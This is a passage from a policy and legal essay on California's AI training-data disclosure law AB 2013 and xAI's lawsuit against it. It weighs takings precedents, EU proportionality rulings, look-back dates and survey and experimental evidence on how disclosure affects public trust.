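| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Possible taking |
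| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection in the amended law | No taking |

Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee that companies' data would stay secret. Monsanto pointed to another statute that made it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets without authority. The majority replied that a ban on unauthorised leaks is no guarantee that Congress will never authorise disclosure. The pesticide industry had also long been a subject of public concern and regulation, so a company had to expect that the government might one day publish its data. Justice O'Connor disagreed about this period because she thought the ban on leaks did give companies a reasonable expectation of secrecy.

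The 1972 amendments explicitly promised that if a company marked data as a trade secret, the EPA would not publish it or use it for another applicant without the company's permission. Even for other data, a later applicant needed permission unless it offered reasonable compensation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1984). Monsanto could therefore rely on secrecy when it submitted data in 1975, and the government would owe it money if the EPA broke the promise and the statute's compensation scheme paid too little.

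From October 1978, Monsanto knew the law's new terms, which gave it ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients and, for most other data, 15 years in which competitors had to offer payment. The Court said that submitting data on those terms in exchange for permission to sell "can hardly be called a taking".

The oldest data received no protection, so the case doesn't support a general rule that older secrets deserve more. Protection depended on whether the government had promised secrecy. The Court also went by when Monsanto submitted the data rather than when it did the research, so a study finished in 1975 but submitted in 1979 would fall under the 1978 terms.

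The Court denied Monsanto an injunction against the programme because the owner of a trade secret could be paid afterwards. The law sent disputes over payment to arbitration, and a company that was still dissatisfied could sue the government for compensation.

### Tobacco ingredients and drug prices

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a 1996 Massachusetts law that required them to report the ingredients of each brand. The state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. Many of the recipes were older than the law, and the federal government had until then collected ingredient lists in confidence. A federal appeals court struck the law down.

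Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought publication removed the recipes' entire value and was automatically a taking. The other applied the *Penn Central* factors and wanted the state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroyed valuable secrets. He also did not accept that permission to keep selling cigarettes was, like pesticide registration, a benefit for which a company could be expected to give up its secrets.

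The decision is useful to AI developers, but it has limits. Massachusetts wanted lists of ingredients by brand, which are much closer to a recipe than a summary of data sources is. The decision also does not bind courts in California, which follow a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit.

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) reached the opposite result. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report information behind the prices of certain drugs. The state publishes most of it but keeps trade secrets confidential unless the public interest requires their release. FindLaw notes that the law had not yet forced the disclosure of any trade secrets. PhRMA, the industry's association, challenged the whole law without waiting for a particular release. It won in the trial court but lost on appeal, with one of the three judges dissenting in part.

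In its petition for Supreme Court review, PhRMA (2026) asked whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. In a supporting brief, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning also hurts companies outside the drug industry. That reasoning fits AI less well than drugs, because in early 2023 AI development was one of the least regulated industries in the United States.

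### xAI's case against California

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before developers had to comply with AB 2013. It claimed that the required summaries of training data would take its trade secrets, compel it to speak, and leave it guessing what the law meant.

xAI argues that it relied on state and federal trade secret protection when it began investing in its datasets in early 2023. The AB 2013 bill was introduced in January 2024, a few months after xAI released its first model. Because the law reaches back to January 2022, xAI argues, it applies to investments the company made when it "had no notice" that it might have to disclose them.

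The last step strengthens xAI's argument less than it seems to, because xAI had not begun developing models in January 2022 and the law's first year of look-back doesn't affect it. Its real complaint is about the data it chose between spring 2023 and January 2024. A company that had been building models since 2020 could make the argument more strongly.

xAI also contrasts AB 2013 with the Oregon law. Oregon considers the public interest before it releases a secret, whereas California has a single rule for everyone and gives developers no way to mark information as confidential. This is probably xAI's best point under the third *Penn Central* factor.

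California answered that the law does not require developers to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). A developer can describe its sources in general terms and keep its methods secret. For example, Hattingh says a company with a new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

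OpenAI's and Anthropic's short summaries help the state's defense. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that if the attorney general accepts them, xAI will have to show why a similar summary would harm it more than it harms its competitors. But if a summary that names no dataset is enough, the law takes no trade secrets partly because it requires developers to disclose so little.

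### The order of 4 March 2026

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did find that xAI had the right to sue, because it had published only a limited disclosure and California would not rule out enforcement.

The takings claim failed at its first step. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. Bloomberg Law quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company did not allege that it used any dataset its competitors lacked, that its datasets were much larger or smaller than theirs, or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. It also conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap.

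A company would lose a trade secret by describing it in a public court filing, but courts let parties file sensitive documents under seal. xAI itself cites court orders that protect AI training data in copyright cases. It could therefore make its claim much stronger by returning with one or two specific examples, such as an archive that no competitor is known to use. The March claim failed too early to settle whether a look-back date upsets reasonable expectations.

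The claim about compelled speech came closer to succeeding. xAI wanted the judge to apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must be closely fitted to a compelling purpose. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so he applied a less demanding test. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, since the evidence did not yet show whether the law required more than it needed to.

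The look-back date could matter to that question. xAI argues that a law meant to help consumers choose a model has no reason to cover models they no longer regularly use. A state could most easily respond by limiting the look-back to models that are still available, or by naming a second purpose, such as helping artists find out whether a developer used their work.

xAI argued that the law is vague because it defines neither "dataset" nor "data point" and doesn't indicate whether a summary should be one page or 100. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

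### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Its reply brief added that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

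The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They also questioned the state. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked where California's power to demand information ends.

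The court had published no decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused the case while it waits, but developers must still comply with the law. California can probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has requested money to do so.

The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, but the judges' reasoning could affect other statutes. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling on speech could undermine disclosure laws across the country. A ruling on trade secrets would probably affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act less. Hattingh points out that both laws exempt trade secrets and that preventing mass deaths, which they aim to do, is a stronger public interest than product comparison.

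### Data choices before, during and after the bill

A court that applied *Monsanto*'s method to AB 2013 would consider what a developer could have known at each stage. xAI's releases began before the bill was introduced and continued after it was signed.

| Period | What a developer could know | xAI's releases | Reliance argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2024 | General trade-secret law, no California bill | Grok-1 | Strongest |
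| January to 28 September 2024 | A bill that might change or fail | Grok-2 | Weaker |
| After 28 September 2024 | The text of the law | Grok-3, Grok-4 | Very weak |

Even trade secrets from the first period look more like pesticide data from before 1972 than data from 1975. California had never told AI developers that it would keep their data sources secret. Its trade-secret law stops competitors and former employees from misusing secrets, but it does not guarantee that the legislature will never require disclosure. xAI could reply that the Court also relied on the fact that pesticide makers had long been closely regulated, and that AI developers had not been. That argument has some merit, but an absence of regulation is a weaker basis for expecting secrecy than the written promise Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978.

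The months between introduction and signature are harder to judge. Most companies would be unwise to plan around every bill, because many fail and others change greatly. But a developer that chose its data in August 2024 could still have kept a record and considered whether it would be willing to publish it. In its motion, xAI stresses that it invested "well before" the bill's introduction, which suggests that later investments deserve less protection.

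These periods depend on when the developer made its choices, which is usually months before a release. xAI, for example, probably chose some of Grok-2's data in 2023. But if a developer reuses a 2023 dataset in a model it releases in 2026, *Monsanto* suggests that the later date counts, because the developer puts the data to a new use after learning the terms. A developer that keeps reusing its best data will therefore have few secrets that belong only to the first period.

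Old secrets also tend to be worth less. Suppose knowledge of a developer's sources would be worth $10 million to its competitors when new, and loses half its value each year. After three years it is worth:

$10 million × 0.5^3 = $1.25 million

The real rate is unknown, and an exclusive archive may stay valuable for much longer. But if the pattern is roughly right, the developer has the strongest claim about expectations for the information that does the least economic harm when disclosed.

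European disclosures will weaken some of these claims further. xAI can't claim secrecy in California for facts it has already published in its EU summary for Grok 4.5, and it will also have to publish summaries for its older models on the EU market.

### Leaving the market

California can argue that AB 2013 only sets a condition for doing business in the state, and that a developer that values its secrets more than its Californian customers can leave the California market. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Monsanto*, noting that the company could decline to register a pesticide in the United States and sell it only abroad.

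Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, finds this argument considerably weaker for the look-back. A developer can decide not to release a model next year, but it can't undo a release from 2023. How much this matters depends on whether AB 2013 covers systems that developers withdrew before 2026, which its wording leaves unclear. If it doesn't, a developer had 15 months after the governor signed the law to withdraw an old model and avoid the duty. If it does, the developer couldn't avoid the duty, and the state can't describe disclosure as a condition the developer chose to accept.

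Even for models still on sale, the state shouldn't rely too much on developers' freedom to leave the market. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that they could avoid this by selling something else. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government may grant in return for property. It distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. *Horne* concerned the physical seizure of a crop, so it applies less directly to a disclosure rule, but it suggests that a state can more safely attach conditions to a model that could help someone build a weapon than to an image generator.

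The state also replies that developers should have expected regulation. Hattingh points out that California already requires disclosures about the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and menstrual products. He adds that the law has no long tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, because such summaries are new. He thinks nobody who entered the industry in 2023 could reasonably assume that it would stay unregulated.

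The argument that developers should have expected disclosure rules is persuasive about the general subject of the law. The European Parliament proposed requiring a summary of training data in June 2023, before xAI released any model. A well-advised company would have noticed, though a foreign proposal was a poor guide to what California would do. The argument is much less persuasive about details, such as the number of data points or the date a developer first used each dataset. It also goes too far if a state can use it for any rule in any new industry, because companies would then never have an expectation worth protecting. A court could reasonably accept that developers had to expect questions about whether they used personal or copyrighted data, and still hesitate to uphold a demand for a complete list of sources from 2023.

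### Redaction, confidential filing and a later look-back date

A legislature can avoid most of this dispute when it drafts the law. None of the available remedies is free.

| Remedy | Effect on a takings claim | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes most of it, because the developer publishes no secrets | The developer makes the first decision about what is secret |
| Confidential filing | Removes most of it while the file stays confidential | The public doesn't see the information |
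| Later look-back date | Removes most of the reliance argument | No information about earlier models |
| Compensation | Lets the state pay for a taking and keep the law | The state has to value secrets and may owe large sums |

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted versions. Sokhansanj calls provisions like this a safety valve. For training data, such a provision might let developers withhold nearly everything. xAI claims trade secrecy for the sources, sizes and types of its datasets and for how they serve a model's purpose. Those are four of AB 2013's twelve disclosure items, and five of the other eight require only a yes or no answer.

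Someone other than the developer therefore needs to check the redactions. The legislature could require the developer to send the full version to a regulator, which could order the developer to publish anything that isn't really secret. Under the 2016 reform of the US chemicals law, most confidentiality claims also expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. A limit of two or three years would suit AI data better because models become outdated quickly.

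Confidential filing gives the regulator the full disclosure while keeping it from competitors. It also reduces the risk of a free speech challenge. Under *Stolfi*, a requirement to disclose information directly to the public generally faces a stricter test than a requirement to report it to the government, unless the disclosure is commercial speech. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as requiring direct disclosure to the public. Confidential filing works well for compute figures and safety tests, which a regulator can use without publishing them, but it does little to help an artist who wants to know whether a developer copied her work.

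Under *Monsanto*, if a law promises that filings will stay secret, companies may rely on that promise, and a later legislature may have to pay compensation to publish them. SB 53 exempts developers' internal-use summaries from California's public-records law. If the state decided in 2029 to publish the summaries from 2026, the developers would be in a similar position to Monsanto's in the 1970s.

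Musser therefore advises legislatures not to promise permanent secrecy. A law could state from the start that the regulator may publish a filing after a certain time, or when it finds a serious risk to the public. He acknowledges that scholars disagree about how much this helps. Some think a company has no claim if nobody promised it secrecy, while others object to making a company give up property in return for a licence.

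He also recommends letting companies claim compensation through arbitration, as the pesticide law did. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts will generally not block a law as a taking if the owner can sue for compensation. A clear procedure would therefore make courts less likely to block the whole statute over one developer's secret. The drawback is that arbitrators would have to put a value on secrets such as a list of old websites.

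The bluntest remedy is to move the look-back date later. If AB 2013 had covered only systems released after its introduction in January 2024, xAI could hardly have complained about Grok-1. But the public would have learned nothing about the models released in 2022 and 2023, whose training data prompted much of the demand for disclosure.

It seems better to keep the early date and require less for the oldest models. For a model released before the bill's introduction, the developer could answer the yes-or-no questions publicly and file its list of sources confidentially. Newer models would need the full public summary. In its motion, xAI objects to the yes-or-no questions only if they require more than a yes or a no, which suggests that this would work.

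### Trade secrets in EU law

In the same dispute, European courts would mainly ask whether the disclosure law is proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, but a law may limit both if it pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive does not prevent other laws from requiring disclosure in the public interest.

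The closest precedent concerns animal feed. After several food-safety crises, including mad cow disease, a 2002 directive required manufacturers to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label, within a margin of 15% either way, and to give customers the exact percentages on request. In *ABNA* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the labelling requirement but struck down the duty to give exact figures. An exact recipe would let customers and competitors copy the feed, and the approximate figures were normally enough to protect health.

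The AI Act takes a similar approach to its required summary of training data. Under its preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The template asks for size ranges and a partial list of web domains, which is closer to an approximate description of the data than an exact one. The Commission can obtain more detailed documents from a provider, but it must protect the secrets in them.

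The age of the recipes was not a factor in *ABNA*, and a secret from 2023 would probably get no special treatment under EU law just because it came before the AI Act. The provider of an old model would do better to argue that a particular detail reveals too much relative to what readers gain from it, though that argument is equally strong for a model released in 2026.

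## What a cut-off does to public trust

A lawful cut-off can still leave people suspicious of the law. The public wants to know that AI developers are held accountable for what they do, while developers want to know that a legislature won't change the rules for work they have already finished. A drafter can easily gain one kind of trust while losing the other.

### Why a forward-only rule might serve both

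If a disclosure law covers only future training runs, developers can keep records as they train, and the public gets reports that someone can check. A report on a model from 2022 might depend on what a few engineers remember. If a developer confidently published such an account of its training data and a lawsuit later proved it wrong, people would have reason to doubt its reports on new models too.

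xAI makes the developers' case most fully. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company describes trade-secret protection as something states have always offered innovators, who would be unlikely to invest without it. It adds that the cost of finding and summarising information about its datasets rises with a model's age.

People who favour disclosure may also have a practical reason to accept a forward-only rule, because a look-back gives developers another ground to sue. Sokhansanj thinks that AB 2013's coverage of older models could strengthen a claim for the loss of trade secrets. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave transparency laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". He blames the companies, not the look-back, but a legislature might still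 leave out the look-back to give them fewer grounds to sue.

But the look-back explains only part of xAI's resistance. xAI could have made its free-speech and vagueness claims against a law that covered only new models, and OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents without suing. Europe gave older models a long grace period, yet most large developers still did not publish summaries for new ones before enforcement approached. Developers seem to respond to enforcement at least as much as to fair notice.

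### Why it might damage the public's trust

The day after a forward-only law begins to apply, someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice is almost certainly using a model that the law exempts, and probably doesn't know it. The developer of an exempt model can lawfully refuse to describe its training data, which gives the user little reason to trust the law.

Civil-society groups have made the broader argument in defence of AB 2013. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's press statement *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, legal fellow Stephany Kim objected to companies "deciding what the public gets to know about them". The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, called transparency a "prerequisite for accountability, competition, and democratic oversight". Both groups were defending the law as a whole, so applying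 their words to its 2022 date is an inference, but an easy one, because exempting old models lets companies decide what to reveal about them.

Exempting older models from disclosure could hide harmful training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of web images, and found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used parts of the collection to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Thiel could do this because the dataset was open and its use was known. If the developers had kept their sources private, a disclosure law limited to models released from 2026 would not have helped him identify those sources.

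Developers replace most models within a few years, so the damage to trust should fade for people who only want to choose a product, but it won't fade for an artist who believes a company copied her work in 2022. To her, the exemption can look like a decision to let the company keep its secret, even if the legislature was thinking only about lost records.

### What surveys say about mandatory rules

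Surveys published in 2025 found low confidence in AI companies and wide support for regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or let it develop faster with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules. In a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% said AI needed regulation.

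None of these questions mentions reports on training data or models released before a law, so the answers don't show where a drafter should put a cut-off. Someone who wants rules for AI in general may or may not think it unfair to demand records from 2022. Pew's figure on government suggests that people have low expectations, and either an exemption or an ambitious look-back that produces only generalities could confirm them.

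A legislature could commission a better survey question, such as "Should a company that released an AI system in 2023 have to publish where its training data came from, even if no law then required it to keep records?" Half the sample could hear the question without its last clause. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much people care about fairness to developers once somebody mentions it.

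### Whether disclosure makes people more trusting

Experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure on trust depends on what people learn and how much detail they get.

In 2016, René Kizilcec tested how explaining a grading system affects trust in it, using 103 students in an online course. Other students graded their essays, and software adjusted the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they read a short explanation of the adjustment. If the explanation also included the raw grades and details of the calculation, their trust was again lower. Students who received roughly the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they read.

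Disclosure can also hurt honest people. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI in their work. This finding applies poorly to AI developers, since nobody is surprised that they use AI. Still, a developer that admits to using personal or pirated data may well be trusted less than a rival that did the same but reported it vaguely.

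An experiment by Alexander Erlei and colleagues (2026) is closer to the AI market. Participants in a simulated market chose whether to rely on AI systems, some of which were poor, and the researchers varied how much information participants had about the systems. Hidden defects discouraged people from using AI, while partial disclosure helped them choose better. This is mildly encouraging for summaries that leave some things out.

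All three experiments showed people the information just before they made a judgement, but most users will never see a training-data summary on a company's website. The experiments also didn't ask anyone to judge a developer's account of a model that predates a law, so they offer little guidance on whether a stated gap in old records would seem honest or evasive. Kizilcec's result suggests putting a short explanation of what is missing, and why, before any technical detail.

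More trust isn't always the right goal. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people need to place their trust well, which sometimes means withholding it. If a report on a 2022 model reveals that the developer used pirated books, readers should trust that developer less, and that would be a success for the law.

### Who uses a training-data summary

xAI argues that AB 2013 does little for consumers, who care how a model performs and lack the expertise to judge a list of datasets. It would rather they read its model cards, which include tests of political bias and of how a model responds when asked to give a wrong answer. In xAI's view, the main beneficiaries of the summaries are competitors. On appeal it called "consumer curiosity" the only interest that California had asserted, and an insufficient one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure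 law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

Research on other disclosures gives xAI some support. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found in 2014 that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. At the lower rate, 100,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would still read its summary, but probably few of them would switch chatbots because of it.

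California replies that the facts help people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The trial judge broadly agreed. In extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gives the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use a summary, but accepted that later evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use for important decisions.

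The more convincing examples involve businesses. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, describes several:

- A financial adviser may break securities rules if an AI tool has absorbed inside information.
- A company in a regulated industry may be liable for breaches of copyright or health privacy.
- A hospital may miss symptoms in younger patients if a diagnostic model learned only from older ones.

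Employers have a similar problem, since applicants are already suing over AI hiring tools. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* argues that companies can't assess their exposure without some transparency. These buyers have money at stake and staff to read a summary, and may keep an old model for years because they have built a product on it.

xAI's preferred alternative also depends partly on training data. If a model has already seen the questions in a performance test, its score will overstate its ability. Researchers call this benchmark contamination, and it is one of the problems that MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) lists as things undisclosed training data can conceal. A consumer who relies only on test scores, as xAI recommends, needs somebody to check for it.

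Most members of the public would benefit from disclosure indirectly, through reporters and researchers. The Knight Institute argues that transparency laws help people as citizens as well as consumers. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), explains that the public can benefit without reading the reports because reporters and researchers use them to assess risks. One reporter is enough to find a problem and publish it. The Center adds that removing certain data may be the best safeguard against a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it without information about the training data.

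This is a good answer to the claim that consumers won't read the summaries. It also exposes a tension in xAI's position, because an independent expert could probably learn something from any summary detailed enough to help a competitor. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also point out that xAI rejects the comparison between summaries and ingredient labels, yet compared training data to ingredients when it argued about trade secrets at a hearing in February 2026.

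The supporters' case is also weak in one respect, because the documents developers have published would answer few of these questions. From the phrase "public web pages", a financial adviser can't tell whether the data included inside information, and a researcher can't tell whether it included a particular test. xAI's criticism is therefore stronger against the existing summaries than against the idea of disclosure. A look-back date adds little to public understanding unless the law also requires answers specific enough to use.

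In a 2014 review, George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman concluded that disclosure often works by changing what companies do, even when consumers ignore it. A developer that expects reporters to read its summary may avoid a disreputable source, but it can't do so for a training run it finished in 2022. For old models, the benefit of disclosure has to come from decisions that people can still make, such as whether to sue, stop using the model or ask the developer to withdraw it.

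### Dealing with the past without a look-back date

A legislature that chooses a forward-only rule can still respond to questions about older models in at least four ways. A duty to keep records, however, binds developers even if it requires no report.

| Option | What the public learns | Effect on developers' trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Whatever developers choose to publish | None lost | Developers with the most to hide can stay silent |
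| Public list of exempt models, with reasons | Which models have no duty, and why | Little or none lost | Nothing about the training itself |
| Duty to preserve records | Nothing immediately | Some lost, if the future use is unclear | Depends on someone asking for the records later |
| Independent inquiry | A detailed account of selected events | Depends on the inquiry's scope and powers | Slow, and covers few cases |

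#### Voluntary reports

Microsoft's early summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2 are an example, but the big disputes over training data are not mainly about small research models.

People also tend not to be suspicious enough when information is withheld. In an experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), one player saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player had to guess it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. If the same happens with AI, a developer that publishes nothing about its 2022 models will keep more public trust than it deserves. A regulator could reduce this effect by offering a standard form and listing which developers have completed it.

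#### A public list of exemptions

The US chemicals law, for example, required the EPA to compile a public inventory of the existing chemicals that the law exempted. Anyone could check whether a chemical was on the list, though companies could keep some identities confidential. Being listed didn't mean that a chemical was safe, and an AI register would likewise need a clear statement that an exempt model has not passed any review.

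A public list of exempt AI models would be short and cheap to produce. It could give each model's name, its release date, the duty that doesn't apply and the date the exemption ends. Developers would benefit too, because outsiders sometimes can't tell a lawful exemption from a missed deadline. A sentence explaining the cut-off matters as much as the list. People can judge a reason such as "Developers were not required to keep these records", but they may suspect lobbying if the date is unexplained.

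#### Preserving records

Courts already order companies to preserve evidence. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, and that autumn the court ended the duty to keep new logs. Chat logs are far more sensitive than a list of training datasets, but the case shows that people may lose trust in a preservation duty if it covers too much.

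Developers may also suspect that a legislature wants the records for a look-back duty it hasn't yet announced. The law can ease that suspicion by stating who may ask for the records, why they may ask, and how long the developer must keep them.

#### An independent inquiry

A parliament can hold an inquiry, as Australia's did after the Medicare incident, but an individual artist can't expect one to investigate her complaint.

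The United States has examined older practices more systematically. In 1994 President Clinton set up an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate secret, government-sponsored research dating back to the 1940s. The committee recovered and published many records and issued its report in 1995. It could get these records largely because government agencies held the files and had orders to search them. A similar committee on AI training would need either the developers' cooperation or a legal power to demand documents. It would also have to decide in advance whether companies that cooperated could still face lawsuits over what it found.

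None of these options guarantees that a photographer can find out whether a developer copied her pictures in 2022. Preserving records comes closest, because a court could later order the developer to produce them in a lawsuit. But she would first have to suspect the right company and pay for a lawyer.
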